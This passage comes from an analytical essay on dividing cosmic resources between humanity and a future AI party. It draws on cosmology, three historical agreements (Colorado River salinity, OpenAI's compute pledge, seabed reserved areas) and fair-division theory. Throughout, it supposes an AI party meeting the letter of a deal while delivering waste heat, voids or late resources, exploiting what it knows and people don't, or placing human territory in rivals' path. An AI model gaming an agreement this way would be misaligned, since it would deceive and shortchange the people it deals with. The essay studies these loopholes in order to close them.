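Krauss and Starkman also considered letting the machines compute where they are and send home only the answers. This avoids losing energy in transit, but each machine has to finish before it loses contact. They found that this approach would process about a sixth as many bits as gathering the energy at home. A civilization that didn't need to bring its results together could compute more in total by spreading out and letting each cluster work alone.

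The layout of humanity's share matters as well as its size. If the territory were scattered evenly, people could bring only 1/64 to 1/22 of its energy to one place. If they instead held one percent of the reachable volume as a single ball around Earth, its radius would be about 3.6 billion light years. Under the corrected version of the model, they could bring home about 80 percent of the ball's energy.

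Isolation protects the weaker party. Once a cluster that belongs to people has lost contact with the AI party's clusters, no AI outside it can attack it, tax it or break the agreement. If humanity instead owned one percent of every cluster, it would share each of them with the AI party forever.

### If dark energy is weakening

All these distances rest on the assumption that dark energy stays constant, and cosmologists have grown less sure of that since 2024. *Challenges to the cosmological constant model* (2026) describes how quickly the doubts grew. In January 2024, the Dark Energy Survey released its final supernova data, which fitted slightly better if dark energy changed over time. That April, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, released results that also fitted better with changing dark energy when combined with other data.

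DESI's next analysis, in March 2025, strengthened the case a little. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that DESI's data alone differed from constant dark energy by 2.3 sigma. The difference was 3.1 sigma when microwave background data were added, and between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma with supernova data, depending on the catalogue. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least three sigma about once in 370 tries. Physicists usually wait for five sigma, about one in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery.

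The evidence in 2026 has been mixed. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026) combined all six years of Dark Energy Survey data with DESI's map and found a difference of 2.3 sigma without the microwave background. When the microwave background was included, adding the survey's measurements of how galaxies cluster and bend light lowered the result from 3.2 to 3.0 sigma. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses South Pole Telescope observations, found that two of the three main supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey's final results still don't quite fit the standard theory.

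Experts disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as very convinced by DESI's result. The cosmologist George Efstathiou is more confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data than the team is that the result isn't a fluke. DESI's full five-year analysis should appear in 2027, but it may not settle the matter. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) cites a projection that DESI and microwave background data combined would reach only 3.9 sigma, even if DESI's survey were extended, so a discovery would also need better supernova data.

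Depending on how dark energy behaves, the reachable universe could be finite or unlimited. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies are reachable. If w settles between −1/3 and 0, a ship could in principle reach any galaxy, given enough time. If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears everything apart, including atoms.

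The Dark Energy Survey and DESI give a present value of about −0.84 for dark energy's equation of state, and the value is rising. If it kept rising in a straight line, it would pass −1/3 when distances between galaxies had roughly doubled, and the horizon would then stop limiting travel. This is only an illustration, because the straight line describes the past, nobody knows whether it will continue, and the uncertainty in its slope is more than half the slope itself. Schilling mentions the remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, which would limit how long anyone's plans could last.

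If the agreement gave humanity a fixed region equal to one percent of today's 16.5-billion-light-year sphere, and the horizon later turned out not to exist, the AI party could keep everything beyond the sphere. Promising a percentage of all reachable space wouldn't be enough by itself, because one percent of an endless region has no definite size. The agreement would need to give people one percent of each new region as somebody reached it. That rule would also end the dispute over top speeds, as long as people could check where the AI party's probes had gone.

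### Rivals

Other civilizations could make the total much smaller. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, models civilizations that appear at random and all expand at the same speed. To estimate how common they are, he uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories that make observers in exactly our situation more likely to exist. The assumption favours a universe with many civilizations, but not so many that one would already have taken over the Milky Way.

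Suppose astronomers searched the whole sky and found no expanding civilizations. By Olson's formula, the expected fraction of the universe that such civilizations would never touch is about

1/(1 + 164v³),

where v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, about 5 percent would remain untouched, and at 80 percent of light speed, about 1 percent. These figures describe the universe as a whole and not the region around Earth, but they suggest that rivals could take a large part of the space humanity and the AI party had agreed to divide.

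Olson calls the self-indication assumption the weakest part of his argument. There is also some evidence that rivals are rare or slow. Armstrong and Sandberg count about 2.6 million galaxies from which probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached Earth by now, but no probes seem to have come.

The parties couldn't be sure of detecting rival civilizations before signing the agreement. Ord points out that an expanding civilization could hide by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer warn anyone outside the region the civilization would eventually settle. An AI party that suspected where rivals were coming from could assign humanity the territory in their path, using it as a buffer. Humanity would then hold its one percent only until the rivals arrived. To prevent this, the agreement could require both sides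 to bear losses in proportion to their shares, with the AI party replacing most of any territory that humanity lost.

### Whole clusters or one large ball

Allotting whole galaxy clusters would prevent humanity's share from being made up of cosmic voids. Clusters are full of matter, gravity holds them together, and they eventually become safe from outside attack. They would also be convenient to settle. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that aiming probes at clusters or superclusters and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by another factor of a hundred or a thousand.

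But one percent of the clusters is a poor share because it contains little matter. In Hellwing and colleagues' simulation, all the nodes together hold 13.4 percent of the mass, so one percent of that is 0.13 percent of all matter. People would get more matter from one percent of space, even if it were entirely in voids. To get one percent of all matter from clusters, they would need about 7.5 percent of the clusters by mass. They would then own only about 0.003 percent of space and would give up nearly all the dark energy and cold sky that space contains.

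The parties would also have to weigh each cluster. If they only counted clusters, the AI party could stretch the definition to include small groups. The Local Group has 55 galaxies, while the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years away, has about 1,000. Distance also matters. If people travelled to Virgo at half the speed of light and the AI party's machines travelled at 99 percent, the machines would arrive about 50 million years earlier and have plenty of time to use up fuel. The agreement would have to forbid that and give people a way to detect it.

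A share made up only of distant clusters would leave out the solar system. Ord expects journeys between galaxy groups to take millions of years and to be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans, so people alive at the signing would need territory in the solar system.

One large ball of space might work better than scattered clusters. Ord cites roughly 300 million light years as the scale above which the universe starts to look the same everywhere. A ball containing one percent of the reachable volume has a radius about twelve times that, so the AI party couldn't find one that was mostly void. If the ball were centred on Earth, it would include the Milky Way, people could pool most of the ball's energy, and ships averaging 22 percent of light speed could reach every part of the ball.

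The AI party would have good reason to object. The nearest one percent is worth much more than an average one percent, because its owner can use it billions of years sooner. The AI party would also start out inside humanity's territory and need permission to cross it. It might ask humanity to accept a smaller ball in return for these advantages. The two sides would then be bargaining over how much a year's delay is worth, which they can't determine by measuring volume.

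### An empty corner

One percent of the space inside the horizon contains about 200 million galaxies on average. If the parties calculate the total from probes that coast at half the speed of light, humanity's share shrinks to a volume that would contain about 2.9 million on average. If the AI party then allocates that volume entirely from voids, the share contains about as much matter as 500,000 average galaxies, or 1/400 of what people might have expected.

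That is still a galaxy's worth of matter for every 16,000 people, though most of it would be dark matter and thin gas. But the AI party could also choose voids at the limit of the slower probes' range. People with such probes would need many tens of billions of years to get there. If they set out 100 million years late, they would never reach any of it.

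## Three real agreements that kept the number and lost the value

The loopholes in light, mass, negentropy, computation and space all involve an AI party that doesn't exist yet. But governments and companies have already made promises with similar gaps, some of them long enough ago that we can check how they turned out. A treaty on the Colorado River fixed how much water Mexico would get but, whether by oversight or by choice, not how salty it could be. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power, as measured on a single day during a period of enormous growth. The law of the sea reserves part of the seabed for developing countries, but a Canadian company now owns two of the firms that won rights there.

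### Salt in the Colorado

Under the *Treaty Relative To The Utilization Of Waters Of Colorado And Tijuana Rivers* (1944), the United States guarantees Mexico 1.5 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, or about 1.85 billion cubic metres. The treaty set minimum and maximum flows for the winter and summer months, let Mexico change a month's order by up to 20 percent on thirty days' notice, and limited the height of the water surface in a canal at the border. But it set no limit on salt, and it allowed Mexico's water to come "from any and all sources" in the river.

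For more than a decade this did no harm. According to *The Mexican Salinity Problem*, a chapter in a US Interior Department history, the water reaching Mexico was generally at most about 100 parts per million (ppm) saltier than the water at Imperial Dam, the last large structure that diverts the river to American users. Mexico was also getting nearly three times its quota, with an average of 4.24 million acre-feet a year arriving at the northern boundary between 1951 and 1960.

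In 1961, the Wellton-Mohawk irrigation district in Arizona began pumping salty groundwater from under its fields into the river. The drainage contained about 6,000 ppm of salt. It entered the river below Imperial Dam and above the point where Mexico takes its water, so it reached Mexican farmers but not the Americans who drew from the dam. At about the same time, the United States began storing more water in its reservoirs. Over the next ten years, the flow at the northern boundary averaged 1.52 million acre-feet a year, which was enough to meet the quota but left far less fresh water to dilute the drainage.

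The average salinity of Mexico's water rose from about 800 ppm in 1960 to 1,500 ppm in 1962. Over the full quota, that increase adds 1.3 million tonnes of salt a year. Salinity was higher in winter. In *Memorandum from Ambassador Mann to Edwin M. Martin, May 19*, Mann (1962), the American ambassador to Mexico, put it at 2,500 to 2,800 ppm for the winter of 1961. He added that farmers on similar soils in California's Imperial Valley were already having trouble with water at 900 ppm.

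Nobody seems to have planned this as a way of giving Mexico less. In that first winter, the United States got no credit for the drainage. Mexico was obliged to take 900 cubic feet a second and was receiving about 1,340, so the district could have dumped its salty water elsewhere without using any more river water. Later the United States counted the drainage toward its obligation. By the early 1970s, about 525,000 acre-feet a year, or 35 percent of the quota, was drainage from American land below Imperial Dam.

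The two countries had understood the treaty differently from the start. When the US Senate considered it, witnesses in favour testified that the United States could deliver farm drainage however salty it became, and one thought the river might eventually reach 2,700 ppm. Mann wrote that the Mexican Senate's hearings clearly showed that Mexico had not understood the treaty that way. The American side had examined this gap and found it convenient, while the Mexican side was unaware of it. An AI negotiating with people would probably have a much greater advantage of the same kind.

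### Twelve years of repairs

Mexico objected in November 1961. The first remedy was a five-year agreement, Minute 218, which the two governments signed in March 1965. According to *Updating the Hoover Dam Documents*, the United States extended a drain so that the salty water could flow around Mexico's intake, drilled more wells so that the district could pump its saltiest water when Mexico wasn't taking water, and released about 40,000 acre-feet a year of stored water as a partial replacement. These measures cost $12 million. By 1971, average salinity had fallen to 1,240 ppm.

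The United States then offered to reduce the water's salinity to about 1,130 ppm. The offer was based on what irrigation engineers call salt balance, under which the land below Imperial Dam would send no more salt to Mexico than it received in its own irrigation water. Mexico refused, because its farmers would still get saltier water than American farmers got at the dam.

Under another interim agreement in 1972, the United States diverted part of the drainage around Mexico's intake and replaced it with better water. Mexico asked it to divert the rest too, even though the United States would not replace that water and would still count it toward Mexico's quota. Mexico was giving up roughly 95,000 acre-feet a year, about 6 percent of the 1.5 million the treaty guaranteed, to keep the salt out of its remaining water, but was still credited with the full amount.

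The lasting solution came in the International Boundary and Water Commission's *Minute No. 242* (1973), which limits the average salinity of most of Mexico's water to 115 ppm, plus or minus 30, above the average at Imperial Dam. The limit took effect in June 1974, more than twelve years after Mexico first objected.

| Period | Average salinity of water delivered to Mexico |
|---|---|
| 1960 | about 800 ppm |
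| 1962 | 1,500 ppm |
| 1971 | 1,240 ppm |
| Year to June 1973 | 980 ppm |
| 1975 | 964 ppm |
| 2024 | 859 ppm |

Tying the limit to the salinity at Imperial Dam was clever because the limit moves with the water Americans use themselves. A fixed ceiling would have become too strict or too loose as the whole river changed. If Americans let the river above the dam get saltier, their own farmers suffer too. Similarly, an AI party could be barred from giving humanity matter or energy much worse than what it keeps for its own use. That rule would work poorly where the two sides need different things. For example, if only the AI party had a black hole, it could get energy from iron that humanity couldn't.

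Even when a limit is good, deliveries end up close to it. According to yearly figures from the International Boundary and Water Commission (2026), Mexico's water was 138 ppm saltier than the water at Imperial Dam in 2024. From 2006 to 2024 the difference was above 115 ppm every year and averaged 136 ppm. In 2019 it reached 149 ppm by the American count, 4 ppm above the permitted range.

The United States and Mexico have separate counts because their laboratories use different methods. For 2024 the gap was 125 ppm by the Mexican count and 138 by the American one. The negotiators had allowed for this by writing two limits into Minute 242, 115 ppm by one method and 121 by the other. The two sides also exchange samples and test again if their results are too far apart. Agreeing on the free energy of a star would be harder than agreeing on the amount of salt in water, which is easy to measure.

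The repair also covered only part of the quota. About 140,000 acre-feet a year, or 9 percent, reaches Mexico farther south, where the agreement requires only that the water be about as salty as it had usually been. The salinity of that water averaged 1,191 ppm in 2024.

The United States built a desalting plant to clean the Wellton-Mohawk drainage and, as a temporary measure, sent the water down a long drain to a marsh in Mexico. Half a century later the drain is still in use. Cattails grow well in the water that ruined crops, and the marsh has grown into the largest wetland in the Colorado delta. It holds most of the surviving Yuma Ridgway's rails, an endangered bird.

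### A fifth of the computers of 2023

The total that a percentage refers to can cause as much trouble as quality. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to try to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The words "to date" fixed the total on the day of the announcement, so computers OpenAI acquired later would add nothing to the share.

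OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Friar, the company's chief financial officer, measures computing in units of electrical power, so OpenAI also has a problem with its choice of unit. By April 2026, the company had secured more than 10 gigawatts in the United States, though not all of it was running yet, according to *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026).

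If OpenAI had secured roughly 0.2 gigawatts by July 2023, a fifth of that is 40 megawatts. The pledge could mean 40 megawatts throughout the four years, or 10 megawatts each year, adding up to 20 percent by the end. The table shows both readings as a fraction of the growing total.

| OpenAI's capacity | 40 megawatts throughout | 10 megawatts throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: 0.2 GW | 20% | 5% |
| 2024: 0.6 GW | 6.7% | 1.7% |
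| 2025: 1.9 GW | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Secured by April 2026: 10 GW | 0.4% | 0.1% |

These figures are rough. OpenAI may have signed contracts by July 2023 for computers it wasn't yet running, which would make the base larger. But newer chips do more computation per watt, so the share would have shrunk faster if we counted operations.

According to press accounts, the team didn't receive even the smaller version of what it expected. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that its allocation never came close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most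 of the computing power coming in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

All six sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Even so, OpenAI had not clearly broken its promise by then. The promise had no schedule, so OpenAI could deliver nearly all of the compute in the final year, which ends in July 2027. Without a schedule, an AI party that owed a stock of energy could likewise deliver it over 10^30 years.

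The pledge's wording changed as people repeated it. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five senators asked about 20 percent of the company's "computing resources", without the words "secured to date". In August 2024, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it would uphold its promise of 20 percent of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. On the 2025 figures, a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would be 380 megawatts, more than nine times the 40 megawatts that the original wording supports. A reader of the exchange could easily have thought the larger promise was still in force.

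The purpose had become broader too. NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company". In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but the work was to be on controlling superintelligence. The new team's work was also meant to be additional to existing work on making products like ChatGPT safe. If that existing work counts, OpenAI could meet part of its pledge by relabelling what it was already doing. An AI party could similarly count the power it uses to keep Earth's climate stable as part of humanity's one percent.

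A fixed amount protects people if the total shrinks, as it would if the AI party dimmed the Sun. But it becomes a smaller share if the total grows, and OpenAI's total grew more than ninefold in two years. An agreement could cover both cases by promising the larger of a fixed amount and a percentage of the current total.

### Control of the reserved seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) addresses quality more carefully. It covers mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, which it treats as belonging to humanity as a whole. A company from a rich country that wants to explore there has to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its data on both. The International Seabed Authority, which issues the contracts, then chooses one part to reserve for developing countries or for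 its own mining enterprise. Because one party divides and the other chooses, a company that put all the rich deposits in one part might lose them.

Even when the division is fair, the benefit can go elsewhere. A company may apply for a reserved area if it is sponsored by a developing country and under the effective control of that country or another developing one. The Convention doesn't define effective control, which could mean that the country regulates the company or that its government or citizens own it. The Authority has accepted companies that are registered in the sponsoring country but owned from abroad.

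Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources, which signed an exploration contract in 2011 for about 75,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed between Hawaii and Mexico. Tonga Offshore Mining signed one for a similar area in 2012. The Metals Company, based in Vancouver, now owns both companies. Nauru and Tonga would receive payments if mining went ahead, but most of any profit would go to shareholders elsewhere, even though the whole area still counts as reserved for developing countries.

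Defenders of these arrangements have a reasonable case. The metals lie in nodules more than four kilometres down, and exploring for them costs far more than a country as small as Nauru could spend. Without foreign money, its right to the seabed might never be worth anything. People with a right to sunlight but no collectors would be in a similar position.

The arrangement also depends on who sees the data. In August 2022, The New York Times reported that, starting some fifteen years earlier, staff at the Authority had given information about the reserved areas to executives of the business that became The Metals Company. According to the newspaper, this helped the executives identify the most valuable tracts. The company and the Authority denied wrongdoing. If the report is right, data meant to help developing countries choose well instead helped a foreign company choose tracts before it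 had found a sponsor.

By the start of 2026, the Authority still hadn't adopted rules for commercial mining, so the reserved areas had produced no income from minerals. Meanwhile, in April 2025, The Metals Company's American subsidiary had applied to the US government for a permit to mine in the same part of the Pacific, including seabed covered by Nauru's contract. The United States has never joined the Convention and issues such permits under its own 1980 law. The Authority objected that no country may license mining there unilaterally, while the company maintained that it could legally proceed under American law. The company filed a larger application in January 2026. The original fifteen-year term of Nauru's contract ended that July.

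### Complaints an AI party could ignore

Mexico got its salt limit because it could put legal and diplomatic pressure on the United States. Mann expected Mexico to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice and to win support from Latin American governments at the Organization of American States and from the Soviet bloc at the United Nations. President Kennedy was also about to visit Mexico. Mann was inclined to think the American reading of the treaty was correct, but he didn't think the United States had a serious chance of winning in court. He argued that general principles of law require people to act reasonably when their actions affect others, and that no court would let an irrigation district dump salt into a river with impunity.

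So law outside the treaty covered what its wording left out, and a court could apply that law. People dealing with an AI party that controlled most of the solar system might have neither. They might also have little that the AI party wanted. Mexico could turn down the offer of 1,130 ppm and expect a better one because the United States wanted its cooperation on other matters. People who turned down an AI party's offer might get nothing.

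OpenAI's pledge seems a closer match. The company controlled the computers, kept the accounts and decided what its own words meant, while the intended beneficiaries, roughly all of humanity, had no contract to enforce. Senators could still write letters, and staff could resign and talk to reporters, but an AI party might have no employees willing to do that.

The comparison could also overstate the risk. This section includes only agreements that went wrong, so it can't show how often such promises fail. The parties were also divided internally. The State Department wanted a settlement with Mexico while the Arizona district resisted one, and OpenAI's safety team had to compete with the company's other projects for chips. A single AI that had sincerely agreed to a share might have no such factions pulling it away from what people had meant, though a party made up of many AIs probably would.

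The physical changes in the human cases were also mild. Mexico's water became about twice as salty on average, which was enough to cause a twelve-year dispute with the United States. An AI party that delivered iron instead of hydrogen, or heat instead of sunlight, could remove far more of the value. Some of that damage would also be permanent, because hydrogen that has fallen into a black hole can't be recovered. In the Mexicali Valley, by contrast, farmers could lay drains and wash the salt out of their fields, and Minute 242 included American aid for the valley's restoration.

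## Rules of division that do not rest on one unit

The Colorado treaty went wrong because it counted acre-feet and ignored salt. An agreement with an AI party could avoid this kind of mistake by not relying on a single unit. It could give people one percent of every resource separately, measure the share in several units at once, have one side divide and the other choose, or let people sell what they receive. It could also promise people equipment as good as the AI party's own. Any of these rules would have to account for four deliveries that can fully satisfy a share measured in a single unit: waste heat instead of sunlight, thin gas instead of stars and planets, computation delivered a trillion years late, and empty space.

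### Two materials and two dates

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose the AI party will have 1,000 tonnes each of hydrogen and iron early, within a human lifetime, and another 1,000 tonnes of each late, once the universe has cooled. The table shows what one tonne is worth to each side, in points. Each side has its own scale, so human points can't be compared with AI points.

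| One tonne of | Worth to people | Worth to the AI party |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen, early | 8 | 3 |
| Iron, early | 1 | 1 |
| Hydrogen, late | 1 | 2 |
| Iron, late | 0 | 1 |

People want fuel soon and can build with some iron, but they gain little from late deliveries. The AI party is more patient and can use iron as fuel because it has a black hole.

All 4,000 tonnes are worth 10,000 points to people, so a one percent share should be worth 100 points. If the agreement counts only kilograms, the AI party owes 40 tonnes and can deliver all of it as late iron, which is worth nothing to people.

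### The same slice of everything

An equal slice gives humanity the same fraction of every kind of resource at every place and date. In the example, people get ten tonnes from each of the four lots, worth 80 + 10 + 10 + 0 = 100 points. This rule would prevent all four bad payments. The AI party couldn't substitute waste heat for sunlight, because it would owe one percent of each. For the same reason, it couldn't substitute gas for planets, late computation for early computation, or voids for galaxy clusters.

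The best argument for this rule is that nobody has to know what anything is worth. If value is additive, meaning that the whole is worth the sum of its parts, one percent of every part is worth one percent of the total on anyone's scale, including that of descendants who find a use for something that looks worthless today. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2019) connects equal splits to a different condition, convex preferences, which roughly means that people like a mixture at least as much as the extremes. Under that condition, an equal split of private goods guarantees each person as much as they would get if everyone shared their tastes.

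When scale matters, the value of a resource isn't the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a hundredth of a spacecraft is scrap. Nobody can cut a hundredth off a black hole, so people entitled to one percent of it would have to take one percent of its output or use it for one year in every hundred.

The parties would also have to list every kind of resource, unless they drew lots for galaxies. If humanity received a random one percent of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, it would have 200 million. Even if the contents of galaxies varied so much that the standard deviation was ten times the average, humanity's share of any resource would typically be within 0.1 percent of the intended amount. However, the draw would scatter humanity's territory across clusters that will eventually lose contact with each other, and it can't divide a single object such as the Sun.

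To check that a slice is equal, people would need a full inventory of what exists, where and when. They can estimate a galaxy's mass with telescopes, but they can't see what the AI party has stored inside a planet or which discoveries it has kept secret.

### Several tests at once

The agreement could instead require one percent in each of the familiar units: watts, kilograms, free energy, operations and cubic light years. This would block each of the four bad payments on its own. Waste heat would fail a free-energy test based on the heat sink people actually have. Thin gas supplies almost no watts, late computation takes up hardly any space, and an empty region the size of humanity's share contains too little matter.

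But the AI party could combine them. If it handed over just under 6 percent of space, all of it void, people would also have one percent of all matter, by Hellwing and colleagues' figures. The ordinary matter in voids is mostly unburnt hydrogen, so this share would also pass a free-energy test that counted what fusion could release. Waste heat would meet the requirement in watts, and computation done late would meet the requirement in operations. People would have at least one percent in all five units, but almost nothing they could use soon.

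The same problem appears in the example. Suppose the agreement requires one percent of the total mass (40 tonnes) and one percent of the hydrogen (20 tonnes). The AI party can deliver 20 tonnes of late hydrogen and 20 of late iron, worth 20 points to people. If the agreement also requires 20 tonnes to arrive early, the AI party can switch to early iron and keep the hydrogen late. People then get 40 points, with their full shares of hydrogen and of early deliveries, but no early hydrogen. A separate test for early hydrogen would fix this, but adding a test for every such combination would turn the rule into an equal slice.

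Extra tests still help, because adding one can never allow a delivery that the others would have blocked. They also suit people who don't know which unit will matter most, because those people are sure of one percent of whichever it turns out to be. But they require more checking, since people would need to measure both the delivery and the total for each unit, and settle details such as the temperature of the heat sink.

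### One side cuts, the other chooses

In cut and choose, one of two parties with equal claims divides the resource into two pieces it values equally, and the other takes the piece it prefers. Each gets at least half by its own estimate. Peterson and colleagues thought this was a promising way to divide space, and the law of the sea uses a version of it for its reserved areas.

A one percent share needs a small change. The AI party could divide everything into 100 bundles and let people take one. The best of 100 bundles can't be worth less than the average, so if people's values are additive, they get at least one percent by their own reckoning. The AI party can guarantee itself 99 percent by making the bundles equal on its own scale. The two sides don't have to agree about value or trust each other's account of it, which is the rule's great strength. People who understood the bundles would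 never have to accept waste heat or empty space unless they thought it was worth one percent of everything.

In the example, the AI party could offer one bundle of 12.5 tonnes of early hydrogen, worth 100 points to people, and arrange the other 99 so that none was worth more to them. It would give up 37.5 of its own points, compared with 70 for an equal slice. People would do as well as with an equal slice, and the AI party would keep all the gain from matching the bundle to their tastes. *Information Theoretic cutting of a cake* (2012) describes this advantage, in which a cutter who knows that the chooser doesn't care about some item can put it all in the piece the chooser will leave behind. If people cut instead and knew the AI party's tastes equally well, they could end up with 23.3 tonnes of early hydrogen, worth 187 points to them.

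If the two sides divided each year's output afresh, the AI party would soon learn people's tastes. In *Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting*, Brânzei, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) studied two players who divide an identical cake many times. If the chooser always takes its favourite piece, the cutter can use binary search, halving the uncertainty each round, to find the cut that makes the chooser indifferent between the pieces. It can then cut near that point in every later round. The chooser still gets about half by its own measure, but the cutter gets more. By being less predictable, the chooser can hold the cutter to about half on average. *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (2026) finds that the cutter can use a similar search when it makes several cuts.

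### Cutting for billions

An agreement might have many parties, since humanity is billions of people and the AI party could be several AIs. The usual goal is an envy-free division, in which nobody prefers anyone else's share to their own. Mathematicians found a method for three parties around 1960. In 1995, Brams and Taylor found one for any number of parties, but it could take arbitrarily many steps. *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol for Four Agents* (2015) gives a method for four parties that needs at most 203 cuts. In *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-free Cake Cutting Protocol* (2016), Aziz and Mackenzie gave the first method for any number of parties with a limit on steps that depends only on the number of parties.

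Their method starts with one party cutting the cake into as many pieces as there are parties, all equal in its own eyes. The others trim the pieces they like best until everyone can take a different piece without envy. The parties then divide the trimmings in further rounds. One party dominates another when it is so far ahead, by its own estimate, that it wouldn't envy the other even if the other got everything left. Once everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders can stop, and the group divides the rest. A party that answers honestly won't envy anyone, even if the others lie, which is valuable protection when one of them is an AI.

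The difficulty with envy-free division is the number of questions it requires. In 2016, the upper bound for n parties was a tower of six n's, each the exponent of the one below. *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) reduces it to about n^7 log n, with a computer-checked proof, and describes a variant that needs about n^6 log n. For eight billion people, even the variant would take around 10^61 questions, ignoring constant factors. Any envy-free method needs at least roughly n² questions, or about eight billion per person. A proportional division, in which everyone gets at least their fair fraction by their own measure but may envy others, takes only about n log n, or some 33 questions each. It would be more practical for humanity to claim its share as one party and divide it internally by some simpler rule.

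People would also have to understand the method; otherwise they would have to take the AI party's word that it was fair. In *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, Psomas (2026) argues that researchers need a protocol they can follow more than they need a faster one. Aziz and Mackenzie revised the 2016 method after two other researchers found a five-party counterexample to an early version. Psomas knows of no error in the revision but doesn't claim to understand it. Psomas's simpler protocol fits in a few pages. AI models drafted its proofs, and Psomas checked them line by line.

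These methods also assume additive values and can leave people with scattered pieces. With three or more parties, no finite method can guarantee an envy-free division in which everyone gets a single unbroken piece.

### When only one side knows the value

Cut and choose guarantees people a share worth one percent of the total by their own estimate. An AI party with better physics and surveys could exploit errors in that estimate, whichever side did the cutting.

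Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, studied a similar problem, in which two equal owners of a firm want to separate but only one of them knows what it is worth. One owner names a price for a half-share, and the other must buy or sell at that price. In their example, the firm is worth between $400 and $1,000 under joint ownership and $200 more under a single owner. If the uninformed owner names the price, the best choice is $450, half the firm's average value under a single owner. The informed owner then buys when the firm is worth more than average and sells when it is worth less. By their formula, the informed owner can expect $525 and the uninformed owner $375. Morgan (2004), in *Dissolving a partnership (un)fairly*, likewise found that divide and choose favours the chooser when the asset has the same value to everyone but nobody knows it exactly.

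With 100 bundles, the uninformed side could lose far more. Suppose people make 100 bundles that look equal to them, and the AI party keeps the 99 it knows to be best. If the bundles' true values are spread evenly between zero and two percent of the total, the one left for people would be worth about 0.02 percent on average, a fiftieth of the 1 percent the agreement promised.

Letting the AI party cut doesn't protect people who can't tell what the bundles are worth. Suppose that in the example people can see weights and dates but can't tell hydrogen from iron. They would value an early tonne at 4.5 points, the average of 8 for hydrogen and 1 for iron, and a late tonne at half a point. The AI party could then offer a bundle of 25 tonnes of early iron, which would look to people like 112.5 points, more than any other bundle, but would really be worth 25. People could be misled about waste heat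 in the same way if they could measure only watts.

Landeo and Spier show that when the informed owner names the price, the uninformed owner can protect themselves by choosing at random, with equal probability, whether to buy or sell. Each side then expects an equal share. Li (2009), in *Partnership Dissolution and Proprietary Information*, explains that the odds must be even because the informed owner would name the highest possible price if the uninformed owner were more likely to buy. In Landeo and Spier's experiments with 36 students, uninformed players facing informed offers bought 44 to 45 percent of the time, fairly close to half. But when either player could make the offer, neither did in 24 percent of cases.

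A random pick from 100 bundles is worth one percent of the total on average, however the AI party arranges them. But that average doesn't guarantee much, because the AI party could put all 2,000 tonnes of hydrogen and nothing else in one bundle, leaving people a 99 percent chance of getting only iron. To avoid that gamble, the parties could split the resources into many small lots and make a separate draw for each. People would then get close to an equal slice.

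Li, Xue and Wu (2013), in *Partnership dissolution and proprietary information*, warn that cut and choose is fair only if everyone can verify which side is informed. If a lottery decides who proposes, the informed side has the advantage. Few people would doubt that the AI party knew more, so the agreement could require it to cut. People wouldn't have to value anything, but they would have to confirm that the bundles contained everything the AI party held, and draw among the bundles in a way it could neither predict nor influence.

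### Rights people can sell

People who received an equal slice would own many things they couldn't use and might want to exchange. Peterson and colleagues propose tradeable rights for this reason. They rely on the Coase theorem, under which trade leads to efficient use if trading has no costs. When people differ in patience, both sides could gain if the less patient gave up late resources for early ones.

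Suppose people own ten tonnes from each of the four lots and offer their early iron and late materials in exchange for more early hydrogen. The materials they offer are worth 20 points to them and 40 to the AI party. People would accept anything above 2.5 tonnes of early hydrogen, and the AI party would offer up to 13.3. If several AIs competed for the materials, their offers should rise towards 13.3 tonnes. At 13.3 tonnes, people would end up with 23.3 tonnes of early hydrogen, worth 187 points, compared with 100 points for their original holdings.

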